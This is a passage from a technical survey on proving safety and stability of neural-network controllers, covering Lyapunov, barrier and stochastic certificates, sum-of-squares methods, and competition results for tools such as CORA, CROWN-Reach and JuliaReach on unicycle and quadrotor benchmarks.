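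Convergence to an equilibrium x*, a state where the loop stays at rest, requires stronger conditions. V must be zero at x* and positive elsewhere, {V ≤ c} must be bounded, and V′ must be negative throughout the set except at x*. V then decreases along every trajectory in the set toward some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set where L ≤ V ≤ c. This set is closed and bounded, so V′ has a largest value on it, which is negative. V would therefore fall at no less than some fixed rate and eventually drop below L, which is a contradiction. So L = 0, and the state approaches x*, the only place where V is zero.

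A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the theory in 1892. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to x*, and {V ≤ c} lies inside it. Many papers require the stronger inequality V′ ≤ −κV with κ > 0, which also ensures that V decays at least exponentially, with V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−κt).

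For the scalar loop x′ = −x, take V = x². Then

V′ = 2x·(−x) = −2V

so every interval [−a, a] is invariant and every trajectory converges to zero, with κ = 2. The speed also settles the deadline. V falls from 1 to 0.01 within ln(100)/2 ≈ 2.3 s, which proves that every trajectory from [−1, 1] is in the goal [−0.1, 0.1] before T = 3, without computing a reachable set.

The same V can fail when the controller reads the state too rarely. Under sample-and-hold with Δ = 1.2, each period multiplies the state by 2 − e^1.2 ≈ −1.32, so V grows by 74% per period and the loop diverges, even though the certificate is correct for continuous feedback.

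In discrete time, the inequality becomes V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), where g(x) is the next state. It has to hold throughout the set, because a single step could jump from the interior out of the set. An Euler step of 0.1 gives V(0.9x) = 0.81·V(x), so κ = 0.19.

A Lyapunov function V must be smallest at the equilibrium, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) shows why it is needed, using the unstable loop x → 2x and V = (x² − 4)²/5. From 0.25 the state moves to 0.5 and then to 1, while V falls from 3.10 to 2.81 and then to 1.80. V decreases because it has a local maximum at the equilibrium, x = 0, and the state is moving away from it.

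Bounded disturbances need an allowance. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues let V rise by up to ψ(w) in each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

If V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w) at every step and ψ(w) never exceeds v, then {V ≤ ρ} is invariant for every ρ ≥ v/κ, because (1 − κ)ρ + v ≤ ρ. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the Euler step x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1w satisfies this inequality for V = x², κ = 0.1 and ψ(w) = 0.1w². Then v/κ = 0.01, so the smallest of these invariant sets is |x| ≤ 0.1, the same smallest interval that the embedding system gave.

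### Barrier functions: avoidance without convergence

A drone that patrols a corridor never comes to rest, so it has no equilibrium to converge to. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for such cases in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′(x) ≤ 0 throughout the operating domain, under every allowed disturbance.

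B starts at or below zero and never increases, so no trajectory can reach an unsafe state without first leaving the domain.

The third condition is stricter than necessary, since it also restricts motion deep inside the safe region. Ames and colleagues popularised a weaker one. They describe the safe set as the states with h(x) ≥ 0 and require, wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

h′(x) ≥ −α·h(x)

for some α > 0. The value of h may now fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. A trajectory that starts with h > 0 satisfies h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−αt), which stays positive. On the edge itself, the condition reduces to h′ ≥ 0.

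Suppose we add a constant disturbance of 0.5 to the scalar loop, so that x′ = −x + 0.5 and the state settles at 0.5. With h = 1 − x², h falls from 1 toward 0.75 as the state moves from 0 toward 0.5, so B = −h rises and violates the 2004 condition. The weaker condition holds with α = 1 because h′ + h = x² − x + 1 is always positive, which proves that [−1, 1] is invariant.

A barrier function does not prove that a system reaches a goal. For example, the controller u = −x holds every state still, so it satisfies the barrier condition with h′ = 0. A Lyapunov function V always gives a barrier function, h = c − V, which proves avoidance if {V ≤ c} contains the initial set and does not intersect the unsafe set.

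A control barrier function requires only that some allowed command satisfies the inequality in each state, so it proves controlled invariance but not forward invariance under a particular network. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the best command lies at a corner of the allowed range, so a verifier only has to test the corners. For the plant x′ = x + u with u between −4 and 4, the verifier tests two commands in each state, −4 and 4.

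### Checking a candidate on every cell

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, separates the proof rule, which lists the inequalities, from the certificate that satisfies them. The rule needs proving only once, by a person. For each new loop, the work consists of finding a function and checking it:

1. Choose a candidate V. It may be a quadratic function computed from the linearised loop, or a network trained on sampled states.
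2. Join the plant, the controller and V in one graph that outputs F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)·V(x). In continuous time, the graph must also compute ∇V by the chain rule.
3. Choose a box around the equilibrium and a level c. The claim is that every state in the box either has V(x) ≥ c, or has F(x) ≤ 0 and its next state in the box.
4. Search for a state that violates the claim. If the search finds none, bound the graph over the box and split the cells that stay undecided.
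5. If the claim is false, lower c or retrain V on the violating states, and repeat.

A failed candidate does not refute the property, since another function may work.

The single graph matters for the same reason as in reachability analysis. On the cell [0.5, 0.6] of the scalar loop, V(0.9x) is at most 0.2916 and V(x) is at least 0.25. Bounding them separately leaves open a rise of 0.04. But both values come from the same x. A chord above x² and a tangent below it give

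0.81x² − x² ≤ −0.209x + 0.0595

which is at most −0.045 on this cell, so one pass with linear bounds proves the decrease.

### Limiting the region, and the trouble near the equilibrium

Step 3 contains an "or" because network verifiers work on boxes, while the invariant set is only the part of the box where V < c. The box itself is usually not invariant, and states in its corners may diverge, so requiring V to decrease over the whole box would reject many valid certificates.

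An older approach takes the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box, which can leave out most of the box. For V = x₁² + x₂² on a square, this set is a disc that fills 79% of the area. The corresponding ball fills 8% of a six-dimensional cube and 0.03% of a twelve-dimensional one. Li and colleagues allow the sublevel set to extend past the sides of the box and keep only the part inside. In discrete time, they must also prove that the next state stays in the box. In continuous time, the motion must not point outward where the set meets a side.

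A different difficulty arises at the equilibrium, where V and V′ are both zero. A bound with any error cannot prove V′ < 0 right next to the equilibrium. In the scalar loop, interval arithmetic proves x + u < 0 on a cell [r, r + w] only if w < r, so cells must shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes seven cells, but continuing down to zero would take infinitely many. Under the same rule, a system with six state variables needs about 4,000 new cells each time the distance to the equilibrium halves.

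The usual remedy is to exclude a small set from the decrease condition. Li and colleagues choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and prove the decrease only where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. Every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ then enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time and stays there. They treat this as essentially a proof of the region of attraction. It does not prove convergence to the equilibrium, but a reach-and-stay specification does not require that if {V ≤ c₁} lies inside the goal.

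A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. One of the tutorial's code examples accepts F(x) < 10⁻⁶ with κ = 0.1. By the argument for disturbances, this guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. For V = x², x may therefore remain up to about 0.003 from zero.

### Quadrotor certificates

The first published method to train a network controller together with a network Lyapunov function avoids leaving out a set. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, make every part of the loop piecewise linear, so that a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. They fit a leaky-ReLU network φ to the plant's motion. (A leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero.) They shift its output so that the equilibrium is exact, and limit the controller's output to the range the actuators allow. The Lyapunov function is

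V(x) = N(x) − N(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁

where N is another network and |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Without the last term, V would usually be a tilted plane near x* and therefore negative on one side. A large enough matrix R makes it positive on all sides, like a pointed bowl.

Two mixed-integer programs then look for the state in a box that most violates positivity and the one that most violates the decrease. If both worst violations are zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, training uses the violating states in one of two ways. It can add them to a growing training set, or it can reduce the worst violation directly by gradient descent. These are the average times for training and verification together on relatively small boxes:

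| Plant | State variables | Growing training set | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The first planar quadrotor time excludes the two of ten runs that had no result after six hours. The 3D figures come from only three runs.

For the planar quadrotor, they also certified the conditions on a much larger box, with positions within 0.75 of the hover point, pitch up to 90 degrees either way and velocities up to 4. This took about a day. They then simulated 10,000 starts from a slightly larger box, using the original equations of motion. The network brought 9,996 of them to hover, compared with 8,078 for a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller. Many of the regulator's failures came from commands beyond the thrust limits, which its design does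 not take into account.

In the 3D case, the inequality that the solver proved for the learned model is false for the original equations. In simulations with those equations, V sometimes rose. The learned model's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the other plants, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. The simulated drones still reached the hover point every time, but these simulations do not prove that they always will.

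Dai and colleagues also state that their method cannot stabilise a unicycle. A unicycle cannot move directly sideways, so by a theorem Brockett published in 1983, no continuous feedback law can make its goal pose asymptotically stable. Network controllers with ReLU or sigmoid neurons are continuous, so no Lyapunov function can certify that they stabilise the unicycle at that pose. The unicycle benchmark avoids this obstacle because the unicycle only has to enter a box.

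Newer work keeps the plant's sines and cosines in the graph instead of fitting a network to them. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also covers output feedback, where the controller does not read the full state and an observer network estimates it from sensor readings. The certificate must then decrease jointly in the true state and the estimation error, which adds inputs for the verifier to split. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arrangement.

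Two of Yang and colleagues' planar quadrotor models became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify networks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe it under the name LSNC. Each model combines a small ReLU controller, a quadratic Lyapunov function and the drone's equations:

| | State feedback | Output feedback |
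|---|---|---|
| Additional network | none | leaky-ReLU observer |
| Instances | 20 | 20 |
| Size of each sub-region, per dimension | 0.5 of the full region | 0.3 of the full region |
| Time limit per instance | 100 s | 200 s |

VNN-LIB does not include plant equations, so the benchmark's designers put the plant and the Lyapunov function in the ONNX network file. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the next round also used VNN-LIB and ONNX. In principle, any tool that reads both formats and supports the operations in the graph can check such a certificate.

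Of the eight teams in 2024, only the PyRAT developers and the α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, entered it. A solved instance proves much less than stability, because the invariance argument needs the inequality to hold on the whole sublevel set, and halving a six-dimensional region along each axis leaves 1/64 of its volume.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues still uses the planar quadrotor. In it, a model whose training includes the verifier's bounds is five times faster to verify than one trained only on violating states. The tutorial does not report a certificate for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

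### Sums of squares

For the scalar loop with a disturbance, the inequality V(next state) ≤ 0.9V + 0.1w² has a proof without any cells. Subtracting the left side from the right gives

0.9x² + 0.1w² − (0.9x + 0.1w)² = 0.09(x − w)²

A square is never negative, so the inequality holds for every x and w. Sum-of-squares methods automate this argument by using a semidefinite program to search for a V that makes the expressions that must be nonnegative sums of squared polynomials. The same computation finds the certificate and proves it, whereas a network verifier needs a candidate to start from.

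A ReLU is not a polynomial, but polynomial conditions describe its graph exactly. For input z and output y, they are

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y·(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to equal either 0 or z, and the other two determine which. Detailleur and colleagues write such conditions for every neuron and let V depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. For smooth activations, they propose functions shaped like tanh and softplus that polynomial conditions can describe exactly. A controller with ordinary tanh neurons needs an over-approximation instead.

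Earlier sum-of-squares methods fixed a region, searched for V, and ran a second optimisation to find a sublevel set inside the region. Detailleur and colleagues make the region a variable. They start from a small sublevel set of a quadratic function for the linearised loop, then alternate between two programs that enlarge the set. Each intermediate set is invariant and lies in the region of attraction, so the result is valid even if the process is stopped early.

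Their example has two state variables:

- x₁ → x₁ + 0.1x₂
- x₂ → 1.05x₂ + 0.1u, with u between −1 and 1

No controller can stabilise the system from every state, because at x₂ = 2 even the strongest command only holds x₂ in place (1.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 2). The network has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and was trained on 62,500 examples from a model predictive controller. The method certified a region of attraction and stopped after seven rounds, when the solver reached the limit of its numerical precision.

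The polynomials contain two variables for every neuron, one for the current step and one for the next. That makes about 30 variables in this small example, and a full sixth-degree polynomial in 30 variables has almost two million coefficients. Detailleur and colleagues use a sparse selection of terms. The quadrotor benchmark's 192 neurons would make the problem far larger, and the method also requires polynomial plant equations, which neither running model has. Li and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, also criticise sum-of-squares methods for their poor scaling and limited scope. The sizes of the published examples support their criticism.

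The solver's precision is also a limitation. The printed matrix for the certified region has entries of around 10⁻⁶ that would have to be exactly zero in a true sum of squares, so turning the output into a strict proof takes an additional rounding step.

### Random disturbances

When the disturbance is random and unbounded, a certificate can limit how V changes on average. A random sequence is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds the current value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this idea for discrete-time loops. To prove a reach-avoid property with probability at least p, set M = 1/(1 − p) and find a function V with these properties:

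- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 on the initial set.
- V(x) ≥ M on the unsafe set.
- Outside the goal, wherever V(x) ≤ M, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for a fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.99, the threshold M is 100.

The probability follows from an averaging argument. We stop each run when it enters the goal or when V reaches M. Until then, every step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. Since V starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so each run stops with probability one. The expected value of V when the run stops is at most 1. If a fraction q of the runs stopped because V reached M, these runs alone would contribute at least q·M to the average, so q ≤ 1/M = 1 − p. All other runs reach the goal, and they avoid unsafe states because V stays below M.

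Suppose each Euler step of the scalar loop adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, so that the next state is 0.9x plus noise. The initial set is [−1, 1], the goal is [−0.1, 0.1] and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. With V = x², the expected next value is 0.81x² + 0.0001, which is at least 0.0018 below x² outside the goal. V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 4 on the unsafe set, so the probability of reaching the goal without entering the unsafe set is at least 1 − 1/4, or 75%. V = x⁸ also decreases on average outside the goal, but it is at least 256 on the unsafe set, which raises the bound to 99.6% for the same loop. A low bound may therefore be due to a poor choice of V rather than a risky controller.

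These conditions don't set a deadline. The bound 1/ε on the expected number of steps provides one, but it can be very loose. For V = x², the bound is about 560 steps, although the slowest trajectory without noise takes 22. For V = x⁸, ε is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The conditions also guarantee only "avoid until reach", because the argument ends when the run enters the goal.

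Checking the last condition is harder than in the deterministic case because the verifier has to bound an average over the noise for every cell. Žikelić and colleagues test a grid of states and add a margin for how much V can change between grid points. The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables.

A follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), uses a version closer to a Lyapunov function. Its conditions ensure that, with probability one, V converges either to zero or to a value of at least λ, the threshold for unsafe states. V must have a positive minimum outside the goal, so it can converge to zero only if the run enters the goal.

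Abate lists similar certificates for other properties, such as visiting a region repeatedly or eventually staying in one. In 2025, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extended them to bounds on probabilities and gave completeness results, which establish when a certificate must exist. Such a result would make a failed search stronger evidence that the property does not hold, although the right function may still be too complicated for the chosen network. Also in 2025, Rickard, Abate and Margellos replaced the solver with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples. This avoids the scaling problem and does not need the plant's equations, but the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

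## What current tools prove on the unicycle and quadrotor benchmarks

In the 2026 competition, three forward reachability tools proved the unicycle benchmark in 7 to 11 seconds, and two proved the quadrotor benchmark. Certificates have not proved either benchmark.

### The 2026 competition

The developers of each tool submitted a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A server then ran all four tools on the same hardware, with a 64-core AMD processor and 995 GB of memory. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools. They warn that the compromises made to agree on benchmarks may favour some tools, and that running times also depend on the programming language, which is MATLAB for CORA and Julia for JuliaReach.

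Some of the twelve benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions. In the table below, a number is the time in seconds that a tool took to prove the property. "Refuted" means the tool found a violation, "unknown" means it could not decide, and a dash means its developers report no result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
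| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | refuted |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | refuted | refuted | refuted | – |
| Airplane | refuted | refuted | refuted | – |
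| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| CartPole | 227.2, smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, simplified versions | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | – |

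CROWN-Reach's entry for CartPole is inferred from an undecided instance in its results called "Balancing", which matches no other benchmark. The immrax column covers loops with continuous feedback, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

When two or more of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach return a definite verdict on the same instance, the verdicts match. This is some evidence that the verdicts are right, because the tools represent sets differently and come from separate teams. Only docking and the full CartPole box have no definite verdict from any tool.

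### The unicycle: one chance to pass the test

The unicycle's reachable set can grow a lot and still fit inside the goal, which is 24 times as wide as the initial box in x₁, 8 times in x₂, 12 times in heading and 60 times in speed.

The benchmark is hard because simulated cars reach the goal only at the last moment. The only useful reachable set is therefore the one at t = 10, which contains the error from all 50 control periods. If the cars arrived after 6 s and stayed, a tool could stop after 30 periods or use any later set that fit inside the goal. The margin is also small, because the cars have only just entered the goal and are still close to its edge. A car that crossed the edge head-on at a speed of 0.3, a tenth of a second before the deadline, would be only 0.03 inside the goal.

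JuliaReach's developers get the necessary precision by splitting the initial range of x₁ into 3 parts and that of the heading into 7. The resulting 21 boxes take about a third of a second each. The developers don't explain why they split the heading most finely, but the length of the drive is a possible reason. Without correction, a heading error of 0.01 over 10 units moves the car 0.1 sideways, twice the width of the initial position range. Their Taylor models are also linear in the initial state, which leaves a quadratic error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. Splitting the heading into 7 parts therefore reduces the quadratic error from the heading alone by a factor of about 49.

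Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting for CORA or CROWN-Reach on this benchmark. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can follow the curved relation between heading and position without splitting. CROWN-Reach's linear bounds are exact for every ReLU neuron whose input does not change sign, and over such a small box that is nearly all of them. Because the network is so close to linear there, the three designs need similar amounts of computation, and their times differ by less than 4 s.

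### The quadrotor: a hundredfold gap

Unlike the unicycle, the quadrotor has a target narrower than its starting range. Its altitude starts in a range 0.8 wide and must end in a band 0.12 wide, so a proof has to show that the control loop shrinks the spread in altitude to 15% or less of its initial width. Five other variables start in equally wide ranges.

| Tool | Initial set | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
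| CORA | full | proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | full, in 1,024 pieces | proved | 3,466 s (58 minutes) |
| JuliaReach | full | unknown | – |
| JuliaReach | each of six ranges a hundredth as wide | proved | about 10 s |

(JuliaReach's results list 9.5 s next to "unknown". This appears to be the time for the smaller set, which the text gives as 10 s.)

Much of the gap comes from the controller's sigmoid neurons. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear on either side of its corner, but a sigmoid is curved almost everywhere, so straight-line bounds on it always leave some error. This error grows roughly with the square of the input range.

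JuliaReach is the most susceptible to this growth, because its zonotopes and Taylor models both keep only linear dependence on the initial state. Shrinking each range to a hundredth of its width reduces a quadratic error to about a ten-thousandth, while the true set shrinks only to about a hundredth. The error is then small relative to the set, so the proof succeeds. Moderate splitting would help much less. For example, dividing the full set into 1,024 equal boxes would reduce each of the six ranges only to about a third.

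CROWN-Reach also uses linear bounds for the network, but its developers made splitting work by dividing some variables more finely than others. They split the first three variables into 8 parts each and the fourth into 2, and did not split the last two. If the split counts are listed in the order of the state variables, the first three are the north position, east position and altitude. None of these appears on the right-hand side of the plant's equations, so they influence the motion only through the network. Most of the cuts therefore tighten the network's bounds, which suggests that the network was the main source of error, though Sasaki and colleagues do not report how much each source contributed.

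CORA needs no reported splits. Its polynomials can follow each sigmoid's curve, and one pass takes about 0.7 s per control period.

The ratio of about 100 between CORA and CROWN-Reach does not apply to other problems. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CROWN-Reach finds a proof by dividing the initial set into 225 pieces, while CORA's result is unknown. The published hardware list also includes no GPU, so CROWN-Reach may have run without the hardware best suited to its network analysis.

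Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether either proof shows that the drone stays in the band before the 5 s horizon. The proofs therefore support only the weak reading of "remain", that the drone is in the band at 5 s.

### The same benchmarks in discrete time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools in *Closing the Loop*. They replaced each plant with its forward Euler version, in which four of the twelve instances appear to have false specifications. The table gives the times in seconds for the other eight:

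| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 | 111 | 10.0 | inconclusive |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 | 16,348 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | 20.0 | 2.4 |
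| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |

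The unicycle controller in Akinwande and colleagues' paper appears to be the same one used in the 2026 competition. They took their benchmarks from the 2025 round, and the 2026 organisers reused them. In both descriptions, the network has a hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 20 is subtracted from each output. The control period, initial box, goal and disturbance range also match.

The loops around this controller differ, however. In the Euler version, the car drives straight ahead for 0.2 s before its heading changes. At a speed of 1.5 and a turning rate of 1 radian per second, one step puts it about 0.03 away from where the differential equation would. The disturbance can also change at every step, whereas JuliaReach's competition proof holds it constant. CORA's 13.3 s and its 8.0 s in the competition are therefore times for proving different theorems on different computers. The discrete-time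 tests ran on a 16-core desktop with a consumer GPU.

In the discrete-time comparison, the slowest unicycle proof took four and a half hours, about 1,200 times as long as the fastest. The two slowest tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, solve mixed-integer programs. CLIPPER is 50 times as fast as OvertPoly but takes six times as long as CORA. Akinwande and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap between CLIPPER and CORA to the wrapping error in CLIPPER's boxes.

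By their count, CLIPPER solves ten of the twelve instances and CORA eight. Four of the twelve have specifications that appear to be false, and a tool is counted as solving one of these if it computes any reachable set. CLIPPER proves the specification in six instances and CORA in five.

No tool proved the specification for the discrete-time quadrotor, although it only requires the altitude to enter the band at some step. CLIPPER and CORA failed because of the analysis itself, while OvertPoly and OVERTVerify cannot represent the sigmoid controller. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the larger plants to a set representation that becomes more computationally demanding as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA proves the competition's quadrotor specification with the same number of variables. The Euler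 dynamics may be harder for CORA, or it may have lost precision because some of its competition settings have no discrete-time counterpart.

The results for CROWN-Reach are weak evidence about that tool. In the competition it proves seven of these eight instances, all except docking, but here it proves only attitude control. It has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to replace the continuous plant analysis with the Euler map. To be fairer to the other tools, they checked every setting against the developers' competition scripts, and on the unicycle they gave immrax the same two-way heading split that CLIPPER uses. But the table uses "inconclusive" for both program errors and sets that are too large.

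### Fast control rates and a nonlinear limit

CartPole remains unsolved for the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the high control rate, but the target is also unusually tight. The cart's position and the pole's angle each start in a range 0.2 wide, must reach one 0.002 wide, and must then stay there for 2 s, or 100 control periods. Even a small constant error added in each period can accumulate beyond that tolerance.

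Spacecraft docking has only 40 control periods and a linear plant. The spacecraft's speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance to the target

The nonlinearity that Sasaki and colleagues blame comes from a square root of a sum of squares on each side. Tools that work with linear inequalities have to approximate these square roots.

The initial set suggests another reason, since some of its states start just below the speed limit. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner, the distance to the target is 70√2 ≈ 99, so the speed limit is about 0.403. The fastest starting speed is 0.28√2 ≈ 0.396, which leaves a margin of only 0.007, less than 2% of the limit, before the first command has any effect. If the system is moving toward the target, the limit also falls. An over-approximation that is slightly too wide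 will cross the limit almost immediately.

JuliaReach's result fits this explanation. Its developers report a proof that took about 7 s for an initial set with the same positions but half the velocities. Halving the velocities lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198 and raises the smallest initial margin to about 0.205, but the limit remains just as nonlinear.

### Size of the networks and plants

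Every controller in the competition has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. None has more than six outputs except the VerticalCAS networks, which each use nine to select a single advisory. The airplane benchmark has twelve inputs and six outputs, but the tools refute its specification. The quadrotor, with twelve state variables and a controller of 192 hidden neurons, is therefore the largest plant for which a tool proved a property. The unicycle's network has 500 hidden neurons, the most of any single network of stated size with a proof, while docking's has 512 but no proof.

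These numbers describe the benchmarks the organisers chose, not the largest systems the tools can handle. Interval methods have handled a line of vehicles with 200 state variables, and verifiers can analyse much larger networks outside a feedback loop. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. CORA verifies the quadrotor, a nonlinear loop with twelve variables, in 33 s, but gets no answer on the docking benchmark, which has four variables and linear dynamics. The width of the initial set, the margin and the number of control periods matter at least as much as size.

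Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plants and more demanding specifications in future rounds.

### What changed from 2025

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the previous round, which used the same benchmarks and hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, also took part. It proved neither the unicycle nor the quadrotor, and it did not return in 2026. The other tools' results on the two running models barely changed:

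| Benchmark and tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, CORA | 8.1 s | 8.0 s |
| Unicycle, CROWN-Reach | 10.1 s | 10.5 s |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor, CORA | 30.4 s | 33.4 s |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | 3,485 s | 3,466 s |
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | unknown | unknown |

JuliaReach made the only large improvement. It used the same 21 boxes and settings on the unicycle in both years, so the gain came from faster software. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. The rewrite also reduced the time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

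Similarly, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the returning tools verified only one more instance in 2025 than in 2024, on the same twelve benchmarks. Over these three rounds, the set of properties the tools can prove has hardly grown. New methods such as CLIPPER are still appearing, but CLIPPER's published results are for the Euler versions.

Small differences in the times mean little. CORA's time for attitude control rose from 3.4 to 5.2 s between the two rounds and JuliaReach's from 5.7 to 7.2 s, although neither report describes a change to the problem. Both reports give a single time per instance and no measure of variation between runs. Elapsed time can also understate how much computation a proof took. CROWN-Reach analysed its 1,024 quadrotor pieces in parallel, so its 58 minutes of elapsed time could represent many hours of processor time.

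The times also exclude the work of finding good settings. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's developers tuned its parameters for all benchmarks. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.5 on docking to 10⁻⁹ on the pendulums, and its developers chose the splits separately for each problem. An engineer with a new controller would have to find such settings without having seen the same problem in earlier years.

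Most benchmarks also have only one controller per task, so they cannot show how much the result depends on the network. Navigation has two, and CORA verifies one about 180 times as fast as the other, which suggests that the effect can be large.

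## Training a controller so that its specification can be proved

The two networks in the navigation benchmark have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. Both steer the robot past the obstacle to the goal, but CORA takes 412 s to prove this for one and 2.3 s for the other because they were trained differently. The first was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second by a method that takes whole sets of states into account.

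### Why equally good controllers are not equally easy to prove

Bounds depend on a network's weights, and different weights can produce the same function. In the scalar loop, two neurons compute u = −2x. Four neurons can do the same:

u = −12·ReLU(x) + 12·ReLU(−x) + 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(−x)

The two controllers behave identically in every simulation, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately adds up the errors even where the terms themselves cancel. With α = 1/2, the linear bounds become −2x ± 11 instead of −2x ± 1, and one Euler step of 0.1 takes [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. Even the best slopes give [−1.1, 1.1]. At that rate, the computed set enters the unsafe region |x| ≥ 2 after eight steps, although the true set shrinks by 10% per step.

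The ReLU relaxation adds error only at unstable neurons, whose input range includes both negative and positive values. The error grows with the width of that range. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles the width, and doubling its outgoing weight doubles the error's effect on the command. Large weights and many unstable neurons therefore loosen the bounds.

If a controller has a large gain, meaning that a small change in state produces a large change in command, any excess in the computed state set becomes a much larger excess in the command set, even when the bounds on the network are exact. This can widen the state set computed for the next period.

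Sasaki and colleagues included the navigation pair to compare how training affects verification:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 411.6 s, only with recursive splitting | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 134.9 s, with 640 pieces | proved in 22.5 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | unknown | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | proved in 32.6 s, with 225 pieces |

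CORA's developers also invented the training method, so CORA's result alone might only show that the method suits their tool. CROWN-Reach, which comes from a different group and uses different bounds, also needs far fewer pieces. Its running time falls by less than its number of pieces, but it processes the pieces in parallel, so elapsed time can understate the reduction in computation.

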